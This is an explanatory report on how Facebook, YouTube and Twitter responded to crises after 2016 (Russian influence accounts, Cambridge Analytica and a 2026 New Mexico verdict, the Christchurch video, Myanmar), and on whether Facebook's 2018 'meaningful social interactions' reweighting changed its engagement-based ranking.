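# Social media crises after 2016 and the fixes platforms chose

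## How a feed ranks posts, and where a fix can be applied

The social media platforms Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X in 2023) show people other users' posts and videos and sell advertising alongside them. After the US presidential election of November 2016, all three had a series of scandals. Russian operatives had posed as Americans on them during the campaign. A political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. False stories and incitement to violence spread on the platforms in several countries. The companies responded mostly by hiring moderators, building software to detect forbidden material, and enlarging the departments that write and enforce their rules. The industry calls this work "trust and safety", though Facebook calls it "integrity".

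Many critics think the companies fixed the wrong part. They blame the software that picks which posts each person sees, and they say it kept working much as before. Whether they are right depends on how a feed works and on which alterations to it count as a change.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening the app. Facebook (2021), in an engineering account of its News Feed, counted an average of more than 1,000 available posts per user per day. That is far too many to show, so software has to put them in order. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, listed four elements of that process: the inventory of available posts, the signals (data points) about them, the predictions Facebook makes from those signals, and a relevancy score for each post.

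On Facebook, the inventory consists of posts made since the user's last login by their friends, groups and followed Pages, plus some older posts the user never reached. A lightweight model trims these to about 500. Larger neural networks then estimate how likely the user is to engage with each remaining post, such as by liking, commenting on or sharing it. They rely most on past behaviour. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that most large platforms base this estimate on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

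The system multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results, applies any penalty, and sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest:

S = d × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

- S is the score of one post for one user at one moment.
- k is the number of different actions that the system predicts.
- Each p is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that the user will take a given action, such as commenting.
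- Each w is the weight of that action, a number that expresses how much the platform values it.
- d is the demotion factor: 1 for an ordinary post, and less than 1 (say 0.5) for a post of a kind that the platform wants fewer people to see.

Facebook describes nearly the same sum as the one in brackets, except that its weights can differ from person to person. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the same sum in the code that Twitter published in March 2023. In that code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a one-in-ten chance of a reply added more to a post's score (1.35) than a certain retweet did. X (2026), in the notes to its newer code, lists fifteen predicted actions, some of which, including blocking, muting and reporting, have negative weights that lower a post's ranking.

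The single factor d is a simplification, since platforms lower scores at several points and by several methods. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, but that the full algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

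In that sum, a model learns the probabilities from records of behaviour, while people at the company choose the weights and can change them in an afternoon. Li and Gao describe predicting what a user will do as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgment by the platform. Outsiders can see less of the learned part. Gregor Wiedemann cautioned in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the newer X code is less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions openly contained preferences for Musk's posts, whereas a large neural network now controls the selection.

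Nearly everything in the sum is engagement, meaning countable user actions such as likes, comments, reshares, clicks and time spent. Narayanan explains that engineers use engagement as a stand-in for what a company may want, such as revenue or contented users who come back next year. Nobody can measure what one post at one moment contributes to those goals, but a click or a comment gives immediate feedback, and does so for every post. Companies also have a commercial reason to use engagement, since session length, engagement and return visits all measure attention they can sell to advertisers, according to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

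### Where a fix can act

A platform that wants people to see less of some kind of post can intervene at several places along this line.

A platform can remove a post, or the account behind it, so that there is nothing to score. *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that Facebook's parent company, Meta, updated in June 2026, says that the inventory leaves out posts flagged for breaking the rules. X filters posts both before ranking and after it, when it checks for spam, violence and gore. The platform can also leave the post up and attach a label, such as a warning that fact-checkers dispute it. A label affects the score only indirectly, if users who read the warning share the post less and the predictions fall as a result.

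The ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build a feed's software to maximize when it orders posts. In the formula, it is the weighted sum. Removal and labelling are moderation-style fixes, in which a person or a classifier finds a bad output and removes, labels or blocks it without changing the ranking objective.

At the far end of the range, a platform can replace engagement with another target. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several candidates. One is the user's own verdict on a post, which the platform collects through short surveys ("is this post worth your time?") and predicts for everyone else. Others are a quality score that is the same for every viewer and engagement from people who usually disagree with each other. Each option has drawbacks. With surveys, few users respond, and one platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about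 0.2 with people's actual answers. Five of the seven platforms were nevertheless already using such surveys.

This kind of replacement is an objective-level change, meaning that it changes what the system is built or trained to maximize. Switching from one kind of engagement to another is also an objective-level change, but a smaller one. YouTube made such a switch in 2012, when it stopped ranking by clicks alone and began using watch time.

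Demotion and reweighting lie in between. Demotion lowers the ranking score of a class of posts without removing them, by changing d. Reweighting changes one or more of the w's and so affects every post in the feed.

### One post, demoted and reweighted

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a comment at 10 and a reshare at 20. A user's feed has four candidate posts, and the top one is a false rumour that a polling station has closed. A classifier has flagged it but missed a second, similar rumour. All the numbers are invented, and the engagement probabilities are much higher than real ones (Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them).

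| Post | p(like) | p(comment) | p(reshare) | Score | Score after a 50% demotion of the caught rumour | Score after cutting the reshare weight from 20 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour, caught | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Local flood warning | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| Rumour, missed | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

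The demotion lowers only the caught rumour, which falls from first place to last. Its twin, which no classifier flagged, moves up to second. Cutting the reshare weight requires no classifier and drops both rumours below the holiday photo, because most of their score came from reshares. The flood warning also got most of its score from reshares, so it falls to the bottom, below both false rumours. Over time, the new weight would also change what people post, because posts written to be reshared would reach fewer people. A demotion has that effect only on authors who expect to be caught.

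The effect of a demotion depends on the post's original score. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post report on leaked documents, says Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad. This was enough for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. A small change in the size of a demotion can also have a large effect. In a simplified simulation by Narayanan, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely reduced its spread through a network, while making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach to a tenth.

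Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Facebook eventually published a list of roughly three dozen kinds of post that it demotes, including clickbait and posts by repeat offenders. According to the Benton Institute's *Facebook is starting to share more about what it demotes*, the list did not show how much Facebook demoted each kind.

### Did a demotion or a new weight change the ranking?

People who argue about whether "ranking changed little" after 2016 often agree on the events and disagree about how to count these two fixes.

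Demotion changes the order of the feed, and a company that demotes three dozen kinds of post can fairly say that it no longer ranks by engagement alone. But demotion relies on the same detection as removal, and the most engaging of the posts that escape detection still rank highest. Narayanan writes that demoting posts based on, say, a hate-speech score blurs the line between moderation and recommendation. He does not think that adding demotions amounts to a new objective, however, because a platform can demote any amount of material without forming a view of what *should* do well. His argument seems right for a penalty on a narrow class of posts, but it is less convincing where a quality score applies to everything in the feed and carries substantial weight, because the software is then maximizing a mixture of engagement and quality. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms put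 substantial weight on quality measures, and that most large platforms still rank primarily by predicted engagement.

Reweighting has the opposite ambiguity. It is formally a change to the objective, since the software maximizes the weighted sum, but it may only trade one sort of engagement for another, as when Facebook moved in 2018 to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of reactions, comments and reshares. Li and Gao offer some evidence that new weights can achieve little. They rebuilt the 2023 version of Twitter's ranking software, ran it in a simulation fitted to posts about the 2024 US election, and found that changing the weights either barely reduced the advantage of posts from low-credibility sources or increased it. A different rule helped, which held a post back until the system expected it to draw replies and quotes, which take more thought than a like. This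 is a simulation by researchers proposing their own remedy, and it isn't direct evidence about Facebook. But it shows why a change in weights is not enough to establish that a feed improved, which has to be judged by what users saw afterwards.

"Objective" also has more than one meaning inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights in the ranking formula from the measures used to decide whether a new feature launches (usually after a test of a week or two), the targets teams have to meet over six to twelve months, and the company's headline goals, such as daily users or revenue. A platform can change the weights and keep the rest. If engineers may only launch new weights that do not reduce use of the app, engagement still determines which weights can launch.

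### The position in 2016, and the claim

By the end of 2016 the main feeds all ranked by some form of engagement. Facebook had long since replaced its hand-written formula with machine learning, YouTube ranked by expected watch time, and Twitter had introduced a ranked timeline that year. Engagement was not the only factor, as Facebook said its software also estimated how likely a person was to call a story informative, alongside how likely they were to comment and how long they might spend reading (Nieman Lab, 2017). Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote a Facebook employee's 2018 presentation which said that staff often took the value of ranking as "an article of faith".

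Moderation was a separate operation with its own staff. Users reported posts, and reviewers, many of them contractors, checked them against written rules and took some down. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

The claim to be tested is that after 2016 the large platforms responded to crises with moderation-style fixes and left the ranking objective, predicted engagement, largely unchanged. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* made a version of this claim in 2022. It argued that social media companies had hired tens of thousands of moderators, but their software could still recommend any post that stayed within the rules, and the posts closest to breaking them frequently drew the most engagement. The claim would be wrong if a platform had stopped ranking mainly by predicted engagement and had not gone back to it. It would also be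 in doubt if demotions and new weights had together changed what people saw about as much as a new objective would have. People who work on AI safety cite it as a precedent, because if companies under heavy public pressure policed the outputs of one kind of machine-learning system but kept optimizing it for the same target, AI developers might do the same after a crisis.

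## 2016 to 2019: election interference, Cambridge Analytica and violent content

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg that paid its staff to pose online as ordinary people. In the years before the 2016 election, many posed as Americans and ran Facebook Pages, Instagram accounts and Twitter profiles about gun rights, immigration, policing and race. According to the US Justice Department's indictment of February 2018, the wider project, which also had targets in Russia and other countries, had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016.

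Facebook's first disclosure, in September 2017, covered only advertising. Stamos (2017), then its chief security officer, reported that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia, had bought roughly 3,000 ads for about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017. Most of the ads played on social divisions without mentioning the election or a candidate. About a quarter of the ads targeted particular places.

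The IRA's ads reached far fewer people than its unpaid posts. Facebook estimated in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee that 11.4 million Americans had seen at least one of the ads. Roughly 120 IRA Pages published about 80,000 unpaid posts, which appeared in the News Feeds of some 29 million people. Shares may have raised the total to 126 million, about eleven times the audience of the ads. Another 16 million may have seen IRA material only on Instagram.

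The figure of 126 million covers everyone whose feed may have contained at least one IRA post over about two years, whether or not they noticed it. Facebook estimated that about one in 23,000 News Feed items came from the IRA. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Twitter had found more than 2,750 IRA accounts by October 2017, and Twitter raised that count to 3,814 the following January. Google found 18 YouTube channels that probably belonged to the campaign, with 1,108 political videos and about 309,000 American views.

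Facebook deleted about 5.8 million fake accounts in the United States in October 2016, but its automated tools did not yet look for signs of fake accounts devoted to social or political issues. Internet Research Agency accounts that escaped detection got the same distribution as any others. Their posts went to people who followed the Page and to friends of people who liked or shared the posts, so a post written to provoke likes and shares could reach many people without paid advertising.

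The best evidence on whether any of this changed votes comes from Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) used a survey panel of about 1,500 Americans who answered political questions in April and October 2016 and let the researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers counted how many posts from Russian influence accounts could have appeared in each person's timeline, then checked whether people with more of these posts had changed their views, become more polarized or voted differently compared with people with fewer.

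A 2023 study in Nature Communications found no meaningful relationship between US Twitter users' exposure to Russian influence accounts during the 2016 campaign and changes in their attitudes, polarization or voting behavior. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts and about 106 from national news media.

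The study counts against the idea that the Russian posts moved large numbers of voters, but it does not show that Russian interference as a whole had no effect. It covers Twitter, while the IRA's largest known audience was on Facebook, and it leaves out the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. It also compares people who chose whom to follow, so it isn't an experiment. A panel of 1,500 could not detect a tiny shift in votes, and the election was decided by fewer than 80,000 votes in three states.

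The companies targeted fake accounts, political ads and false stories. Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016 and gave people who saw or shared a disputed story more information about it. In 2018 it began requiring political advertisers to prove their identity and location, and opened a public archive of their ads, which Meta keeps searchable for seven years. Facebook also trained its detection software to recognize signs of fake political activity, and believed this caught more than 30,000 additional accounts around the 2017 French election.

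The remedy that most directly addressed the IRA's methods was removing what Facebook calls "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them. Facebook can remove a network's accounts for that deception even if all their posts are true. By 2024 Meta had removed more than 200 such networks.

To do this work, Facebook promised in late 2017 to add more than 10,000 people to its safety and security teams, which would double their size by the end of 2018. On 1 November 2017 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the spending on security would "significantly impact our profitability going forward". Profit still rose by 39% in 2018, to $22.1 billion, but the operating margin fell from 50% to 45%.

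Facebook did change its ranking, but only to demote some content. Stamos listed measures that reduced the reach of habitual clickbait publishers and of links that spammers shared far more often than other people did. Posts that fact-checkers had found false could also appear lower in News Feed. According to a Facebook email that BuzzFeed News published in October 2017, a "false" rating cut a story's later views by 80%, but the process commonly took more than three days. Until then, Facebook ranked the story by predicted engagement, as it did other stories.

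Removing accounts was a reasonable response to the IRA, because the problem with most of its posts was who had written them. A real Texan could have published the same picture about gun rights without breaking a rule. But the removals did not change what the feed rewarded, so other operators could still exploit it. Karen Hao (2021), in *MIT Technology Review*, described an internal Facebook report from October 2019 that found foreign troll farms were reaching 140 million Americans a month. Most of the farms were in Kosovo and Macedonia, and they were apparently after money. Three-quarters of the people they reached followed none of their Pages and saw the posts because Facebook's systems had rated them as engaging. Jeff Allen, who wrote the report, recommended relying less on engagement and adding a measure of how authoritative a Page was, which would have changed the ranking objective itself.

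### Cambridge Analytica

The next scandal was about personal data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app, which about 270,000 people installed. According to KANW's *New Mexico Department of Justice presents Mark Zuckerberg deposition* (2026), the app collected their data and their Facebook friends' data. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. Facebook later estimated that the app had reached as many as 87 million profiles, about 320 for each person who installed it.

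The app could collect so much because Facebook's rules for developers let users give an app access to the profiles of friends who had not installed it. Kogan did break Facebook's rules when he passed the data on. When a lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about the access to friends' profiles for the 2026 trial in New Mexico, he replied that "the person had to grant the app developer permission". That is true of the quiz-takers, but most of the 87 million had never seen the quiz.

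Facebook had narrowed this access before the scandal. In April 2014 it announced that apps would lose most access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps a year to adjust, which was long enough for Kogan's app to finish collecting data. In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that the Cruz campaign was using such data. Facebook banned the app and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the affected users. The story became a worldwide scandal only in March 2018, when *The New York Times* and *The Observer* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

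By then Facebook had already cut off this kind of access to data, so it had to find out who else had used it. Zuckerberg promised an audit of every app that had previously had access to large amounts of data, and repeated the promise in April 2018, when he testified to Congress for about ten hours over two days. By September 2019 Facebook had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers.

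Witnesses at the New Mexico trial disagreed about how serious the audit had been. A former employee said that it had been weakened by pressure to wrap it up and executives' anger over its cost (Salvatore, 2026, *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*). A technology expert testified that Facebook had closed investigations of dubious developers without acting (Salvatore, 2026, *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*). Some of the criticism had come from Facebook's own side, including Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer at the time, and Gibson Dunn, its law firm partner in the investigation. A Meta vice president replied that these critics had not understood the company's data handling (Salvatore, 2026, *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*). Meta's lawyer Dane Butswinkas asked how many other Cambridge Analyticas the jurors had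 heard about and answered, "one" (Boston 25 News, *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico*).

The main regulatory response in the United States came in July 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that Facebook had violated a 2012 privacy order and imposed a $5 billion penalty. A new 20-year order required a privacy committee of independent directors, an outside assessor, privacy reviews of new products, and regular certificates of compliance from Zuckerberg. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, including Rohit Chopra, who objected that it made "no meaningful changes to the company's structure or financial incentives". Critics make a similar complaint about ranking, although Chopra was referring to surveillance and advertising.

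In Britain the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018 and then examined what Cambridge Analytica could do with the data. In October 2020 she reported to Parliament that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some of its own staff had worried it was exaggerating its work in public. She found that it had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum. The scandal is therefore good evidence of a large privacy breach, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone had found a way to steer voters by their personalities.

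None of these remedies changed how Facebook ranked posts, and there was little reason for them to. The data had left through the system for outside apps, which played no part in ordering the feed, and closing that route dealt with the cause. This crisis should therefore not be counted among those after which Facebook "left ranking alone".

### The New Mexico verdict

Meta agreed to pay users $725 million to settle a class action over the Cambridge Analytica leak. Rosenblatt (2023) reported in *Meta says its $725 million lawsuit settlement ends Cambridge Analytica scandal* that Meta tried to use the agreement to end a separate suit that New Mexico had brought in 2021. The attempt failed. In August 2026 nearly every other state dropped its Cambridge Analytica claims as part of a child safety settlement, and New Mexico became the only state to take the matter to trial.

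On 25 September 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that 26 of the 29 public Facebook statements at issue were misleading, The Indian Express reported. The statements, from Zuckerberg and company publications, dealt with hate speech, misinformation and users' control of their data. The jury also found that Facebook had misled people about its investigations into data brokers after the scandal, according to CBS News. Meta won on a few points, mainly about its fact-checking and its efforts to remove harmful content. Its lawyers had argued that the state picked snippets from statements in which the company admitted that its enforcement was imperfect.

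The size of the penalty depended on how the jury counted violations. State law allows up to $5,000 for each one, and the jurors multiplied each misleading statement by the number of people it might have reached. On some counts, according to Boston 25 News, they used the state's whole population of 2.1 million, although New Mexico had about 1.4 million active Facebook users and the state estimated that the breach had exposed about 350,000 residents. The jury counted more than 43 million violations in total. On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew held that these warranted more than $219 billion and then reduced the sum to $25 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in Facebook privacy case* (2026). The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had proposed at most $3.45 billion.

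Mathew found that the deception was intentional. In the Associated Press article *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026), law professor Peter Ormerod calculated that the penalty was about $12,000 for each person in the state and said it was unlike anything else he had seen. The penalty is also five times what the FTC imposed for the whole country.

Meta said it would appeal, though by early November news outlets had not reported a filing. Legal experts interviewed for CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* thought the counting of violations was the weakest part of the judgment, because nobody had proved that any particular resident saw the statements or relied on them. Daryl Lim, another expert CNA interviewed, said a penalty's size alone does not mean it will be overturned, because the statute allows a fine for each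 wilful violation.

*Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects instead that the court counted it as deception when Meta promised to take down harmful posts and then missed some of them. The worry is fair, because a company can comply with a ruling about its statements by promising less, without protecting data better or removing more incitement. The state was also asking for corrections of past statements and an audit of how Meta manages data, which would address its conduct more directly.

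One of the statements that jurors found deceptive was Zuckerberg's claim that "We do not profit from misinformation or hate", which is closely related to the argument about ranking. The state's lawyers argued that Facebook let harmful content spread when that helped its revenue, which Zuckerberg denied in his deposition. But the jury was deciding whether the company's statements had misled consumers, so its verdict does not establish how much the feed promoted such content or what a different ranking would have done.

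### The Christchurch video

Violent content was a problem for Facebook before it became a political crisis. In April 2017 a man in Cleveland posted a video of himself killing a stranger, and a father in Thailand broadcast himself killing his baby daughter. The next month Zuckerberg promised to add 3,000 reviewers over a year to the 4,500 already checking reported posts. In December 2017, after an outcry over extremist videos and disturbing material aimed at children on YouTube, its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said Google would have more than 10,000 people working to address content that broke its rules in 2018.

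On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and used Facebook Live to broadcast 17 minutes of the attack. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched it live, and the first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video. It blocked 1.2 million of those at upload, so about 300,000 got onto the site before it caught them. To block copies, Facebook used software that computes a digital fingerprint of a known video and compares each new upload with it. An altered copy, such as a cropped one or a recording of someone else's screen, can have a different fingerprint, and Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. At YouTube, where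 copies arrived as fast as one a second, managers let software remove suspect videos without human review and temporarily disabled searches for recent uploads.

Facebook's detection software had missed the live broadcast. Guy Rosen, its vice-president for integrity, said such systems learn from many examples and there were few of this kind. He rejected a delay on live video, arguing that it would also slow down the reports that bring in reviewers and emergency services. In May 2019 Facebook instead adopted a "one strike" rule, under which anyone who breaks its most serious rules once loses access to livestreaming for a set period, such as 30 days.

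The same week, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Most of it concerned removal, shared tools and cooperation in emergencies, but the companies also agreed to review how their algorithms might drive users towards such material or amplify it, and to make changes where they found this. Ranking was therefore part of a formal international commitment by 2019, although the pledge set no test for whether a company had kept it.

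Removal was the right kind of fix for the video itself. Nobody argues that a film of a massacre should only be ranked lower, and many of the copies spread because people deliberately edited and re-uploaded them. The right fix for what the gunman had watched before the attack is less clear. New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry reported in 2020 that he claimed YouTube had been a far more significant source of information and inspiration for him than extreme right-wing websites. His account cannot show that recommendations radicalized him, since he may have searched for what he watched. But a system that fingerprints banned videos would not have affected most of what he described, because much of it was legal and within the rules.

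### Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Soldiers killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, Facebook users had posted material that called the Rohingya dogs, maggots and rapists and urged others to kill them. Some of this material came from the army. Paul Mozur (2018) reported in *The New York Times* that as many as 700 people had worked on a military operation that ran fan pages for pop stars and other celebrities and used them to spread propaganda.

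Facebook had entered Myanmar with almost no one able to read what people wrote there. Cheap phones had brought millions of people online within a few years, and most of them used the internet mainly through Facebook. Steve Stecklow (2018) reported for Reuters that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problem posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. He and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site in August 2018. Software was little help, and Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow.

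Facebook's response came late and consisted mainly of moderation. Zuckerberg told the Senate in April 2018 that Facebook would hire dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers, and by November it had 99. In August 2018 it banned 20 people and organizations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and removed Pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers between them. It also reported that its systems had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user complained, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That percentage covers only posts Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up.

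Facebook also commissioned an independent assessment from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR's recommendations included stricter enforcement of Facebook's rules, a formal human rights policy and preparation for Myanmar's 2020 election. When it released the assessment, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform "to foment division and incite offline violence".

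The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and that its response, though better in recent months, had been "slow and ineffective". Investigators had reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and that drew calls from other users to kill him. They reported it four times, and each time Facebook told them it did not break the rules. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, only after the investigators had written to the company directly.

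The mission left open how far posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent and thorough examination. Amnesty International was more certain. It argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's engagement-based systems had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, and that better moderation alone could not have solved the problem. Much of its evidence about the algorithms comes from leaked documents on how Facebook's systems behaved in general, and much less concerns the feed in Myanmar in 2017. The campaign group Global Witness ran a small test in 2021, after the army had seized power. It liked a military fan page from a new account, and several of the pages Facebook then recommended contained posts that broke the company's rules. This is direct evidence of amplification, but it concerns page recommendations rather than the feed, and comes from four years later.

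There is also a good case against blaming Facebook's ranking system. Hostility to the Rohingya long predates Facebook, and the state had stripped most of them of citizenship decades earlier. The army had hundreds of people making propaganda, which would have found an audience under many ranking systems. Even a chronological feed would have shown the army's posts to everyone who followed its pages.

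Facebook treated distribution as part of the problem, but only to a limited extent. In *Understanding Social Media and Conflict* (2019), it said it had begun to reduce the reach of all posts in Myanmar by people who repeatedly broke its rules. This demotion was broader than most, but it still depended on Facebook catching those people first.

Whatever had caused the crisis, Facebook needed to hire people who could read Burmese, since no company can enforce rules in a language it doesn't understand. But hiring them could not show whether the feed had given hatred a larger audience than it would otherwise have had. Facebook could remove an outside attacker's accounts or close a leaking data system, but many of the people who spread hatred of the Rohingya were genuine users whose posts their neighbours wanted to read and share. Measuring the feed's contribution would require comparing what people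 in Myanmar saw in 2017 with what another ranking would have shown them from the same posts. Facebook had the records for such a comparison but has not published one.

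## 2018 to 2021: how Facebook changed its ranking

In January 2018, a few months after disclosing the Russian ads and two months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook began ranking posts in its feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Under this system, a five-word comment could be worth thirty likes. This decision and the corrections Facebook made to it over the next three years are evidence that ranking changed more than a little after 2016.

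Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021. Her lawyers gave internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and news organizations obtained copies with most employees' names blacked out. A former integrity worker told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that many of the documents are informal posts by staff who had no part in the decisions they were discussing. Announcements of new ranking weights and reports of tests are better evidence than the comments beneath them.

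### Why Facebook wanted more comments

Likes, comments and reshares fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and Horwitz, reported that staff feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. Facebook never fully explained the decline, though the teams that studied it thought the growing share of video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. In November 2017 the News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal and built the first version of the metric in just over a month, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

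Facebook publicly explained the change in terms of well-being. Zuckerberg said research had shown that passively consuming media on Facebook was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected them to spend less time on the site. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, wrote that the software would "predict which posts you might want to interact with your friends about". The early changes reduced time spent by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%, according to *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018). Facebook's revenue in the latest quarter at the time was still 47% higher than a year before.

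Both motives were probably real. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Neither motive had much to do with foreign interference or false stories. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former digital strategist, told the *Journal* that Facebook had presented the changes to Republican leaders in June 2018 as a way to counter misinformation, but the internal memos were about falling interaction. MSI is therefore a weak example of a company changing its ranking objective because of a public crisis.

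### The weights, and what they do to two posts

To choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also looked at experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. Metz reports these weights for the first half of 2018:

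| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Shorter comments earned fewer points. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaks, gives a range of 15 to 30 points for comments. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

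These points were part of a metric Facebook used to measure its own success, and engineers then ranked the feed to raise it. MSI therefore changed both the ranking and how the company judged later changes to it.

Suppose post A is a cousin's graduation picture and post B is an article accusing a local politician of fraud. The probabilities are invented. A comment counts for 15 points, and a reaction or reshare for 5.

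| Post | p(like) | p(angry) | p(comment) | p(reshare) | Score by likes alone | MSI score | MSI score with anger at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, graduation picture | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| B, fraud accusation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

A's MSI score is 0.10 + (15 × 0.005) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.225. B's is 0.03 + (5 × 0.03) + (15 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.02) = 0.58. People are more than three times as likely to like the graduation picture, but the accusation scores more than twice as high.

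Comments provide 0.30 of B's 0.58 points, so B still ranks well above A when angry reactions count for nothing. In that case, B stays ahead unless a comment is worth less than about 1.3 likes. A demotion that halves B's original score leaves it at 0.29, which is also above A. B ranks narrowly below A, with 0.215, only if Facebook both applies the demotion and gives angry reactions no weight.

The closeness multiplier could also reverse the order. If all the activity on B came from strangers, its score would drop to 0.174. But a quarrel between close friends would get no such discount, and the formula counted the words in a comment whether or not they were friendly.

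### What publishers and parties did with the new weights

MSI helped Facebook's business. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal research note from November 2019, it also raised revenue. Users also benefited, since they found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

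That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best on its platform. His example was a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A Facebook researcher then examined links to BuzzFeed and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

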